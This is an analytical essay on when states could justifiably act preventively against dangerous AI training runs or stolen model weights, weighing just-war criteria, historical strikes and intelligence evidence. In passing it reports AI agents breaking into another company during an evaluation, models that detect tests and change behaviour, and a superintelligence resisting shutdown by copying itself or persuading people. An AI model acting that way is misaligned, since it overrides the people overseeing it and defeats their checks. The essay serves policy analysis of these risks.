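# When preventive action against dangerous AI training runs and model-weight acquisition would be justified

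## What preventive action is and what it would be aimed at

Preventive action is a measure to stop someone from acquiring a dangerous capability before an attack with it is under way or imminent. Governments and scholars have long argued about when such action is right, mostly in relation to nuclear weapons, such as whether a state may blockade, sabotage or bomb another state's weapons programme years before it produces a weapon. Writers on security have recently extended the argument to artificial intelligence. They are concerned about an AI system that could help its owner build biological weapons or give one state a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to impose its will on all others). They also fear loss of control, in which a system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer stop it.

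Several proposals already depend on when preventive action would be justified. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would halt the most dangerous AI development worldwide. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks.

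### Prevention and its neighbours

Preventive action comes earlier than pre-emption, which is action against an attack that is about to begin. *A more secure world* (2004), the report of a United Nations high-level panel, describes pre-emptive action as a response to an imminent or proximate threat, and preventive action as a response to a threat that is neither. The political scientist Michael Doyle gave an example of each in *Striking First* (2008), a Carnegie Council talk about his book on the subject. In the first, terrorists hijack an aircraft with a radioactive bomb on board and head for an American city. Shooting it down would be pre-emption, and Doyle would let the president order it without asking anyone. In the second, a group with a record of attacks on American embassies buys a nuclear weapon, and the country that harbours the group will do nothing. A strike on the group would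 be prevention, and because there is time to deliberate, Doyle would have the president go to Congress and the UN Security Council first.

The standard historical example of nuclear prevention is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no bomb and the reactor was not yet running. Strict pre-emption, where there is no time left to deliberate, is much rarer. Doyle looked for real cases and found only one that came close, the Dutch move on 8 December 1941 against an expected Japanese attack.

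Deterrence means threatening a response so that the other side decides not to act. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised to answer a nuclear attack in kind, but neither attacked the other's arsenal. Prevention targets the arsenal itself, and states want it partly because a rival's weapons would deter them too. Doyle doubts that the United States would have driven Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 if doing so might have led to a nuclear explosion in Israel or Europe.

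Enforcement responds to a broken rule. After the 1991 war, for example, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and kept sanctions in place to make it comply. A state that acts preventively has no breach to point to and has to rely on a forecast.

Real policies often belong under more than one of these headings. Doyle counts the Iraq sanctions as good prevention, but they were also enforcement. MAIM is deterrence while the threat works and prevention once a state carries it out. The difference between prevention and enforcement currently matters a good deal for AI because no treaty limits the size of training runs. A state that acted against a foreign run today could not cite a treaty violation.

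### Training runs, compute and weights

Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They set up a program with adjustable numbers, feed it data, and let an automatic procedure change the numbers a little at a time until the output improves. This computation, which takes weeks or months on many chips, is the training run. The resulting numbers are the model weights. Scher and colleagues put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions, and stress that nobody can tell from them how the model will act in situations unlike its training. So even the developer does not fully know what a run will produce, and a foreign government knows less than the developer.

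Compute is the chips and computing time used in developing AI. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a little below the compute used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They expect the limit to become more permissive over time, because better algorithms and data make it possible to train more capable models with the same compute.

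An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most around 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that lower speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take roughly 29,000 chip-days, or about a month on a thousand chips. A run a hundred times as large would take 30,000 chips about three months.

Hardware on that scale is hard to hide and hard to move. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that outsiders can probably see into frontier projects and interfere with them as long as training takes many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that this could change. Until it does, anyone who fears the result of a training run has weeks or months in which cutting off the chips, the power or the permission would delay the model's completion.

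A model's weights are a file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief can copy the file without removing the original and can then easily make more copies, so investigators cannot prove that every copy is gone. Stolen plutonium is easier to deal with in this respect because there is a fixed amount of it, and recovering it takes it away from the thief.

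Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement would allow clusters up to that size outside monitored facilities. Such a cluster would be too small to train a forbidden model, since a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take it about five years. But its 1.28 terabytes of memory would be enough to load a stolen trillion-weight model and run it for a modest number of users. Once someone has a stolen copy, a government can still try to keep chips from them, which would make the copy harder to use but would not recover it.

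### The range of measures

Governments have a range of measures to choose from, here in rough order of severity:

1. Diplomacy: protests, negotiations, and offers such as mutual inspection or shared access to the technology.
2. A domestic order, by which a government tells a company on its own territory to halt a run or lock down its weights.
3. Export controls, meaning a refusal to let chips, or the machines that make them, go to certain buyers.
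4. Interdiction, which is stopping a shipment on its way. A blockade is the large-scale version.
5. Cyber sabotage, or damage to a project through its computers.
6. An armed strike on a data centre or on what supplies it.

This ranking is only rough, because severity has more than one dimension. A domestic order can ruin a company without infringing another state's sovereignty. Export controls that deprive a whole economy of chips may do more total harm than sabotage of a single run. Uses of force also differ greatly in severity. Doyle defends the American blockade of Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis as justifiable prevention but thinks an invasion would have been unjustifiable, because it would have violated Cuba's sovereignty and self-determination in a way that the blockade did not.

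Public attention in the AI debate has focused on the step from sabotage to bombing. In the passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the CNAS report treats missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option and suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Whether they would is uncertain, because no state has yet had to decide how to respond to sabotage of a training run on which it had staked its security.

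### The criteria

The United Nations High-level Panel wrote five criteria for the Security Council to use when deciding whether to authorise military force, and also urged individual states to adopt them. The criteria are the seriousness of the threat, a proper purpose, last resort, proportional means, and the balance of consequences. Doyle has four standards, and a Cato Institute review of his book quotes his wording. Lethality is the likely loss of life "if the threat is not eliminated"; likelihood is the probability that the threat will occur; legitimacy covers the traditional just-war tests of proportionality, necessity and deliberation; and legality is the fit with existing law.

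The two lists share many criteria under different names. The table lists evidence and chance of success separately because an intervention against AI could easily fail on either one while meeting every other criterion.

| Criterion | What has to be true | United Nations panel | Doyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | The threatened harm is serious enough to warrant coercion. | Seriousness of threat | Lethality |
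| Nearness | Waiting would remove the chance to prevent the harm. | None of the five | Legitimacy (a last clear chance) |
| Evidence | Credible evidence shows that the danger is real. | Outside the five, as a matter of prudence | Likelihood |
| Chance of success | The measure has a reasonable chance of averting the danger. | Balance of consequences | No separate standard |
| Proportionality | Acting does no more harm than it is likely to prevent. | Balance of consequences | Legitimacy |
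| Last resort | No less harmful measure would do the job well enough. | Last resort; proportional means | Legitimacy (necessity) |
| Purpose | The main aim is to avert the danger, whatever else the actor gains. | Proper purpose | No separate standard |
| Lawfulness | The measure is legal, or as close to legal as the case allows. | A separate question from the five | Legality |
| Moral limits | The measure respects the rights of people who pose no threat. | No separate test | Avoiding harm to non-combatants |
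| Authority | Someone entitled to decide has decided. | The Security Council | Legitimacy (deliberation); legality |

Proportionality in the table means weighing the harm of acting against the harm prevented, which the panel calls the "balance of consequences". The panel instead uses "proportional means" for the minimum force that will meet the threat, which is close to last resort.

The Cato Institute reviewer complains that Doyle's list omits procedure, meaning whether the right institutions have agreed. That seems a fair criticism of the four labels, but less fair to the proposal Doyle presented in the Carnegie Council talk. There he proposed that a president seek approval from Congress and the Security Council, and that a national and an international commission examine any unilateral action afterwards. In any case, authority is important enough to be a separate criterion.

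*Doyle Addresses Debate Over Preemptive Strikes in New Book*, Wachter's account from Columbia Law School, reports Doyle's view that the sanctions on apartheid South Africa, the Cuban blockade and the American counterterrorism measures of 1998 against al-Qaeda met his standards, and that the 2003 invasion of Iraq did not. But he denies that the standards are a recipe, and the panel likewise did not expect its own five standards to give automatic answers.

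The criteria apply differently to AI in two ways. First, the panel had military force in mind, whereas most of the measures listed above fall short of it, and it would be odd to hold an export licence rule to the same standard as a missile strike. Second, the United Nations report calls for credible evidence of both "capability and specific intent". That test suits a government seeking a bomb, but it fits loss of control poorly, because a developer may intend only to make a useful product and still build something it cannot stop.

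### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases give the criteria something definite to work on.

In the rival's run, a nuclear-armed state announces the largest training run so far, at a known site, and says it expects the model to be well ahead of any competitor's. The run breaks no agreement. Nobody doubts that it is happening, but outsiders disagree about what the finished model will be able to do. The state could respond to any forceful action against the run with nuclear weapons.

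The hidden cluster is in a state that has stayed outside an agreement limiting training runs. Member states suspect, from chip purchases and power use, that it has gathered several thousand chips at an undeclared site. They cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model, running an old one or doing something else. The state has promised nothing, so the members cannot hold it to the agreement's limits. Yet they cannot simply ignore the cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States and China alone, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

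In a case of theft, training has finished, and a hostile state or a criminal group has taken the weights of a powerful model from the company that made it. The theft is plainly wrong and has a victim. The open questions are how many copies exist, whether the thief has the chips to run them, and what the thief wants them for. The thief's identity matters because a state has data centres and a government that others can bargain with or threaten, while a criminal group may have neither.

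The company's training run takes place on the territory of the government that wants to stop it. One of the company's systems has caused a serious incident, for example by breaking out of a test environment and damaging computers elsewhere, and the company is still training the successor. The government has inspectors, courts and police and need not fear retaliation by a foreign state, but it must respect the company's legal rights and take competitors abroad into account. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

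## How grave and how near the danger must be

People who want to stop a training run may fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, that humans will lose control of the AI, or that small groups will get hold of the finished model and use it for mass killing. These dangers threaten different people, and the developer's intentions matter much more for some dangers than for others. Evidence that would justify action against one danger may be irrelevant to another.

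### Three dangers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage, only the higher of which amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. A state with the lower level, "subnuclear dominance", could subdue its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with the higher level, a "strategic monopoly", would no longer have to fear those weapons, perhaps because it knows the position of every missile submarine or has a defence that no missile could get through.

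A decisive advantage mainly threatens rival states. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it also threatens the developer's own citizens, because whoever controlled such a system would gain unprecedented power at home. A lead is much less threatening if the state that holds it would never use it for coercion. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) bases a policy on this point. A government that makes its adversaries more confident that it will not use its lead against them may lower the risk of preventive war, even if it cannot reassure them completely.

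Loss of control threatens everyone, including the developer. It could happen gradually, as people hand more and more decisions to AI, or because someone deliberately releases a harmful system. It could also happen by accident when AI systems take over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues call fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion", and illustrate it with 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if those copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year, and safeguards might not keep up.

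A developer's good intentions do not protect against such an accident, and the system need not be hostile to cause one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are mainly concerned that a superintelligent system would harm people as a by-product of some other goal, for instance by consuming resources they need. The relevant facts about the developer are how careful it is and whether it would stop if shown good evidence of danger. It has a strong reason to stop, because it would be among the victims, whereas a state that wants dominance has no such reason to listen to its rivals.

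Misuse by small groups threatens the public in any country. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise, released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could guide a similar group through making a much deadlier biological weapon. The relevant intentions are the users'. A model that never leaves the developer's computers and reliably refuses dangerous requests gives terrorists little help, so this danger depends more on who gets access after training than on the training itself.

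All three dangers, in their worst versions, are grave enough to warrant coercion, so a test of gravity rules out little unless it also requires a minimum probability. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected toll as the certain death of 8,000. Nobody can prove that the risk from a large training run is below one in a million, so a government relying only on this arithmetic could justify bombing almost any large data centre. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. If AI might do anything the laws of physics allow, he writes, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere.

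There is a wide range of risks at which a developer ought to stop but outsiders would not be justified in using force. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the real risk lower. Hendrycks and colleagues would like AI developers to stay near Compton's figure. That figure does not support an equally low minimum for the use of force, because Compton was deciding whether his own side should go ahead with an experiment. Someone who runs a dangerous experiment should have to show that the risk is tiny, but someone who wants to bomb another country's laboratory should have to show that it is substantial.

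### The argument for acting before completion

Most cases for stopping a run rely on some version of this argument:

1. The finished model would have a certain dangerous capability.
2. Someone would use that capability with catastrophic results, or the model would act catastrophically on its own.
3. Nobody would have an effective remedy after the run ended.
4. So the last moment to act comes before the run ends.

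The conclusion depends on all three premises. Someone who gives the first a 50% chance of being true, the second a 50% chance if the first is true, and the third a 50% chance if the first two are true should give all three together only a one in eight chance.

Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and also undermined nuclear deterrence. Fearon doubts that any AI could undermine deterrence. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To change that, an AI would have to enable either a strike that disarmed a nuclear power or a nearly perfect defence.

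A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Fearon points out that even if its enemy had a perfect missile shield, a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's territory. Some obstacles would remain however intelligent the AI was. For example, it could not predict an attack plan that a general chose by flipping a coin in private. Fearon concludes that a decisive advantage is too unlikely to warrant a pre-emptive attack.

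Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, without being improbable. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats superintelligence as impossible, but it does not supply the probability that a government proposing to use force needs. A better reply is that Fearon's argument covers only one of the dangers. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by themselves, and he expects advanced AI to make terrorism with weapons of mass destruction worse.

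Another common reply is that leaders may attack because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Karl Mueller stresses this difference between belief and reality in the same collection as Fearon. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* likewise examines what puts pressure on states to strike. That work helps explain why a war might start but does not justify one, because a false belief that a rival is about to become invincible does not support the first premise.

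Evidence that AI in general is dangerous also does not establish that a particular training run is. To judge that run, an outside government would have to predict a result that even the developer cannot be sure of.

The claim that catastrophe would follow has different weaknesses for different dangers. When the danger is that a state would gain a strategic advantage, the weakness is that the state might not use it. The United States was the only state with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union. Katzke and Futerman answer that supporters of an AI race have given rivals reason to worry. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A company head's essay is weak evidence of what a government would do, though a government's intentions could also change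 once nobody was able to resist it.

The disagreement about loss of control is over how AI systems would behave. Rendall and colleagues say that current systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Their evidence includes reports on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least a 50% chance of emerging by 2043. However, a system can seek power without being able to cause a catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

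Hendrycks and colleagues are much more pessimistic, but about something more specific. They think losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people start an unrestrained intelligence recursion with present safeguards. If they are right, the case against a run meant to start such a recursion is much stronger than the case against one that is merely very large.

Remedies could remain even after a model was finished, because its owner would still have to put it to use. CNAS argues that a state with human-level AI would need to convert it into wealth, power and influence, which would sometimes be unworkable. In Fearon's example of a brilliant design for drone swarms, somebody would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions before they could use the drones. Rivals could use that time to negotiate, steal the technology or strengthen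 their own deterrents.

Rendall and colleagues think this kind of optimism fails for a superintelligent system acting on its own. Such a system would have a strong incentive to stop people from switching it off. It might copy itself across the internet, break into critical systems or persuade people to leave it running. They conclude that the only chance to stop it would come before it reached superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman draw a similar conclusion from the definition of a decisive strategic advantage. If rivals could still deter the owner after the system was complete, the owner's advantage would not be decisive.

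Both replies work only if the model is extraordinarily capable. The danger from a model that helps hackers or terrorists can still be reduced after training, for example by restricting access, monitoring users and repairing the weaknesses it finds. Assuming a more powerful model makes it easier to show that no remedy would remain, but harder to show that this run will produce such a model. An advocate of force has to assume the same capability when arguing that the danger is likely and when arguing that it is irreversible.

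A government that must act before superintelligence arrives does not necessarily have to act before the current training run ends. CNAS warns that the arrival of human-level AI may be neither discrete nor observable. If capabilities grew over many runs, a worried government could call each run the last chance to act, and all but one of those claims would be wrong. It might do better to wait for tests of a partly trained model, although interrupting a run early would probably cause more delay than interrupting it late.

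### Where to draw the line

Any rule about when to act needs a sign that outsiders can look for. Training compute is the easiest candidate because it can give a warning before training starts. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between compute and performance on standard benchmarks, and say the relationship has held across fifteen orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that much larger runs tend to produce better models. It is weaker evidence about any particular run, because a correlation over such a wide range can be very high even if models trained with similar compute differ considerably. Standard benchmarks also measure general ability, and a model may be good at mathematics without being able to escape its developer's control.

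A compute limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. It can also miss a dangerous model trained just below it and catch a harmless one above it. These faults are tolerable when crossing the limit triggers an inspection or a licence application, because officials can correct a mistake, but they would be much harder to accept if it triggered an attack.

Measured capability is closer to what people fear. But developers can measure it properly only once there is a model to test, when the training run may be nearly over, and a foreign government usually cannot test the model at all. Even the developer can get a misleading result. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

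In two decisions from 2026, developers did not treat a dangerous capability as sufficient reason to withhold a model altogether. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest level on its scale. It then released the model with restrictions on its cyber capabilities. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched the same month, had reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones.

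Companies have commercial reasons to prefer restrictions to a halt, so their practice does not determine what governments should do. It does show that a government relying on capability alone would have to explain why restricting access would not be enough. For misuse, the government would have to argue that the safeguards are weak or that someone is likely to steal the weights. Refusing dangerous requests from users does little to prevent loss of control, however, because the danger is what the system does without a request, and this could arise inside the company before any release.

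The developer's stated aims would be an unreliable alternative test. An announced plan to dominate other states would be relevant to the danger of a decisive advantage, and in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI. Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But leaders exaggerate, and a government planning to dominate others could describe its project as medical research. A rule based on stated aims would penalise developers that are open about them, and it would miss accidental loss of control, which no developer intends.

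The start of automated AI research is probably the best marker of a sudden leap. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk war if a rival's leading systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI. But it may be hard to tell when this begins. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully autonomous research from research in which AI assists people, but a company could move from one to the other in small steps, using the same chips and buildings. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages may already be visible in the role of AI coding agents. This marker also doesn't cover misuse, since a model could help someone make a pathogen without doing any AI research.

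None of these markers would justify force by itself. A very large run might justify asking questions, but force would also require evidence of what the model can do, how it behaves when its developers try to control it, and why restrictions on its use would fail.

### From the Caroline to the last window

Lawyers usually trace the requirement of imminence to the destruction of an American steamboat, the Caroline, in December 1837. The boat had been carrying people to rebels against British rule in Canada, who were occupying an island in the Niagara River. A British force found it moored on the American side at night, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. An American died in the raid, and in 1840 New York authorities arrested a Canadian who had boasted of taking part, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *People v. Alexander McLeod, 1841*.

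An annotated edition of *The Webster-Ashburton Treaty* includes the diplomatic letters that followed. In them, Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". This meant showing that warning those on board was impracticable or useless, that the attackers could not wait for daylight or separate the innocent from the guilty, and that seizing the boat would not have been enough. So from the beginning, the requirement that the danger be near was tied to last resort and to the protection of bystanders.

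Lord Ashburton, the British negotiator, replied in July 1842 that the two governments agreed on the principle and disagreed only about whether the raid met it. He quoted Webster's formula but left out the words about having no moment for deliberation. He then asked how long you must wait for the authorities to help if a man is striking you down with a long weapon from ground where you have no right to follow him.

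Even Ashburton's more permissive version gives little support to an attack on a training run. In his example the blows have already begun, whereas a training run is not itself an attack, and it may not even be clear that the developer is making a weapon. There are also weeks or months to protest, negotiate or ask for an inspection, which is what Webster thought Britain should have tried if it could.

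Critics of the Caroline test think it suits visible armies and boats better than modern threats. Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, offered a looser account of imminence in 2012, in a set of principles on self-defence against armed groups such as al-Qaeda. His factors include how immediate the threat is, how probable an attack is, its likely scale, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of attacks, and whether the defender would have another chance to act effectively with less harm to bystanders. Under his principles, a state need not know exactly where or how the attack will come if it has a reasonable and objective basis for thinking one imminent.

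Whether a state will have later opportunities to act is central to what lawyers call the "last window of opportunity" reading of imminence. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an expert study of how international law applies to cyber warfare, gives a well-known version. Most of its experts thought that a state could act when an attacker was clearly committed to an armed attack and the state would otherwise lose its chance to defend itself effectively, which might happen long before the attack. The argument about training runs closely resembles this one, so people who accept it may want to call a run imminent in this sense.

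But the manual's version has two conditions, and a training run normally meets at most one. Other states may be about to lose their chance to interfere with the rival's run, but the rival has not committed itself to an attack and may not yet know whether the finished model would make one possible. Bethlehem's list has a similar gap. Scale and lost opportunities may favour early action, but the list can be applied only if there is an attack whose probability can be judged.

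Without the condition of commitment, asking only whether the window is closing sets a very weak limit. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The window really was closing in both cases, yet the Soviet Union and China both built nuclear weapons and neither has used one in war. These cases show that a window for preventive action can be closing even when the feared attack never comes, though they do not prove that the risk was small, since the world may have been lucky.

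Deterrence was still available after those windows closed, but it may not be after a loss of control. A state with a new bomb must still decide to use it, and others can influence that decision. An uncontrolled AI might cause a disaster without any further human choice, after which there might be nobody to deter. The argument for applying the last-window reading to a training run is probably strongest when a developer has specific evidence that its system is escaping control, understands that evidence and insists on continuing. Its settled decision to continue could play roughly the part that commitment to an attack plays in the *Tallinn Manual*.

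It would still extend the reading rather than apply it. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter refers to an armed attack, which an accident is not, and the engineers involved may not yet have wronged anyone. The extension is harder to defend for misuse by small groups, because there is still time to act after training ends. The developer can still restrict access, and the critical moment comes when someone releases or steals the weights.

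A state that relies on a long window also has to use it. If a run will last three months, the state has time to show the evidence to the developer and to other governments, and to give the developer a chance to pause. How near the danger must be should also depend on the measure the state plans to take. A government that orders a company on its own territory to pause can reverse the order if the fear proves mistaken, so it can reasonably act earlier than a government that plans to bomb someone else's data centre.

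A treaty could replace some of this judgement with an agreed trigger. The draft by Scher and colleagues would expressly allow "Protective Actions" against states that are developing superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort and a review to catch abuses. The parties would not have to argue about whether an attack was near, because they would have agreed in advance that the development itself was dangerous enough to justify action. But the trigger would not bind the state with the hidden cluster, and the members would have to establish what its chips were doing before they could know whether waiting might lose them the chance to act.

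## Establishing the facts before acting

Before a government stops a training run, it has to find out whether the run exists, who is behind it, what the finished model will be able to do, how close it is to completion, and what its owner intends to do with it. After a theft of weights, the government needs similar information about the thief.

The hardest fact to establish depends on the case. For the rival's run, it is capability and intentions. For the hidden cluster, it is whether a run exists. For the company's run, a government can demand records and question staff, so the remaining uncertainty is mainly the company's own about its next model. A company whose weights were stolen may know that someone copied the file but not who did.

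As with the premises in the previous section, these probabilities multiply, so being nearly certain that a run exists cannot make up for weak evidence that it is dangerous.

### What a suspicious sign is worth

Suppose 2% of the clusters that look as suspicious as the hidden cluster host a forbidden run. Analysts then notice a pattern of chip purchases that appears in 90% of clusters with a forbidden run and in 10% of those without one. The probability of a forbidden run is now only about 16%, though many people would put it near 90%. Out of 1,000 such clusters, 20 host a forbidden run, and 18 of those show the pattern. The pattern also appears in 98 of the other 980, so only 18 of the 116 clusters that show it host a forbidden run.

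This applies Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. The new odds equal the old odds times the chance of seeing the sign if the suspicion is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the suspicion is false. Here the purchases multiply the odds by nine, raising them from 2:98 to 18:98.

If a second sign then turns up that is equally reliable and independent of the first, such as a report from someone who works at the site, the odds are multiplied by nine again and the probability rises to about 62%. A third such sign would raise it to 94%. But if the person at the site has only heard a rumour about the chip purchases, the analysts have received the same sign twice, and the probability stays at 16%.

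Two suspicious signs can also have the same innocent cause, even when no source has copied another. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, buys specialised hardware and draws heavy, steady power. Suppose that 60% of the innocent clusters with suspicious purchases also have suspicious power use, compared with 90% of the guilty ones. The power records multiply the odds of guilt by only 1.5, which raises the probability from 16% to about 22%. Analysts who wrongly treated the two signs as independent would have put it at 62%.

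The 2% is the least reliable number in the example, because nobody has a record of past forbidden runs from which to calculate it. An analyst who starts at 20% reaches 69% after one sign, while one who starts at 0.2% stays below 2%. Two advisers can therefore agree about every satellite picture and still disagree about what to do. It would help to require advisers to write down their starting estimates before they see the pictures.

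Failing to find the purchases is also evidence, but its strength depends on how well the suspect can hide them. If analysts look for the purchases and don't find them, the probability falls from 2% to about 0.2%. If a competent evader could disguise the purchases 70% of the time, it falls only to about 1.6%. A search that finds nothing therefore gives a government the least reassurance about the most worrying suspects, because they are the best at hiding.

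### Iraq, al-Kibar and al-Shifa

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded the following March, but searchers found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

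The agencies' claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came almost entirely from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. German intelligence passed on about a hundred reports of what he said, but American intelligence officers never questioned him before the war. The commission also found that the president's daily briefings gave the impression that many reports corroborated each other, when there were very few sources. In terms of the example above, officials repeatedly multiplied the odds for the same sign.

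Two of the commission's other findings seem just as relevant to AI. Analysts thought they saw increasing activity at suspected chemical weapons sites, but part of the apparent increase may have come from satellites photographing those sites more often. Governments that begin searching hard for secret data centres should expect the same effect. The analysts had also come to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons programmes, rather than proof that it did. When satellite images showed a wall where Curveball had described trucks driving through, they attributed the wall to Iraqi deception. When analysts can explain away contrary evidence so easily, the evidence that fits their theory gives it very little support.

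The intelligence was much better in the Syrian case. In 2007 Israel showed the United States photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar and asked President Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir *Decision Points* (2010) that the CIA had high confidence that the building housed a nuclear reactor, but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because analysts could not find the plants needed to turn the reactor's plutonium into a bomb. He told the Israeli prime minister that he could not justify an attack unless his agencies said it was a weapons programme. Israel destroyed the building that September, and in 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that it had very likely been a reactor.

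"Low confidence" here means that the evidence is thin, not that the claim is improbable. American officials told reporters in 2008 that the reactor was unsuited to producing electricity, which made a weapons purpose easier to believe. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that was enough, but Bush was right to treat the reactor and the weapons programme as separate questions. For AI, a facility is even weaker evidence of a dangerous programme, because a large data centre has many more innocent uses than a secret plutonium reactor in a desert.

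American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan and killed a watchman on 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa. The main physical evidence against the factory was a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected nearby, in which a laboratory had found a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. American officials also believed that the factory had financial links to Osama bin Laden. They did not know that a Sudanese businessman had bought it a few months earlier. The US government froze his assets, then released them in 1999 rather than defend its claims in court.

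Senior members of the Clinton administration later told the 9/11 Commission that they still thought the strike was right, citing the soil sample. The commission noted that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. One sample cannot show whether it came from the right place, whether someone mishandled it, or whether the laboratory made a mistake. More samples, tested by a second laboratory, could have answered some of those questions. The United States was in a hurry because it also wanted to hit bin Laden's camps in Afghanistan that day, but it could have struck the factory later.

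### What outsiders can see of an AI project

Hardware is the easiest part of an AI project to observe. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as detectable and quantifiable, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. Investigators can trace chip sales and look for buildings with heavy cooling equipment. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records may reveal a hidden site. They expect data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden to be hard to find with these methods if the operators are also careful about secrecy.

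Power use is another clue. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is hard to take from a public grid unnoticed. But they note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might generate the power itself. They are more optimistic about human sources, including spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews with staff.

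In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) made one of the most detailed public estimates of what size of facility investigators could find. They took the detection methods in eight proposals for international agreements and estimated the size at which each method would stop working. They measured size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

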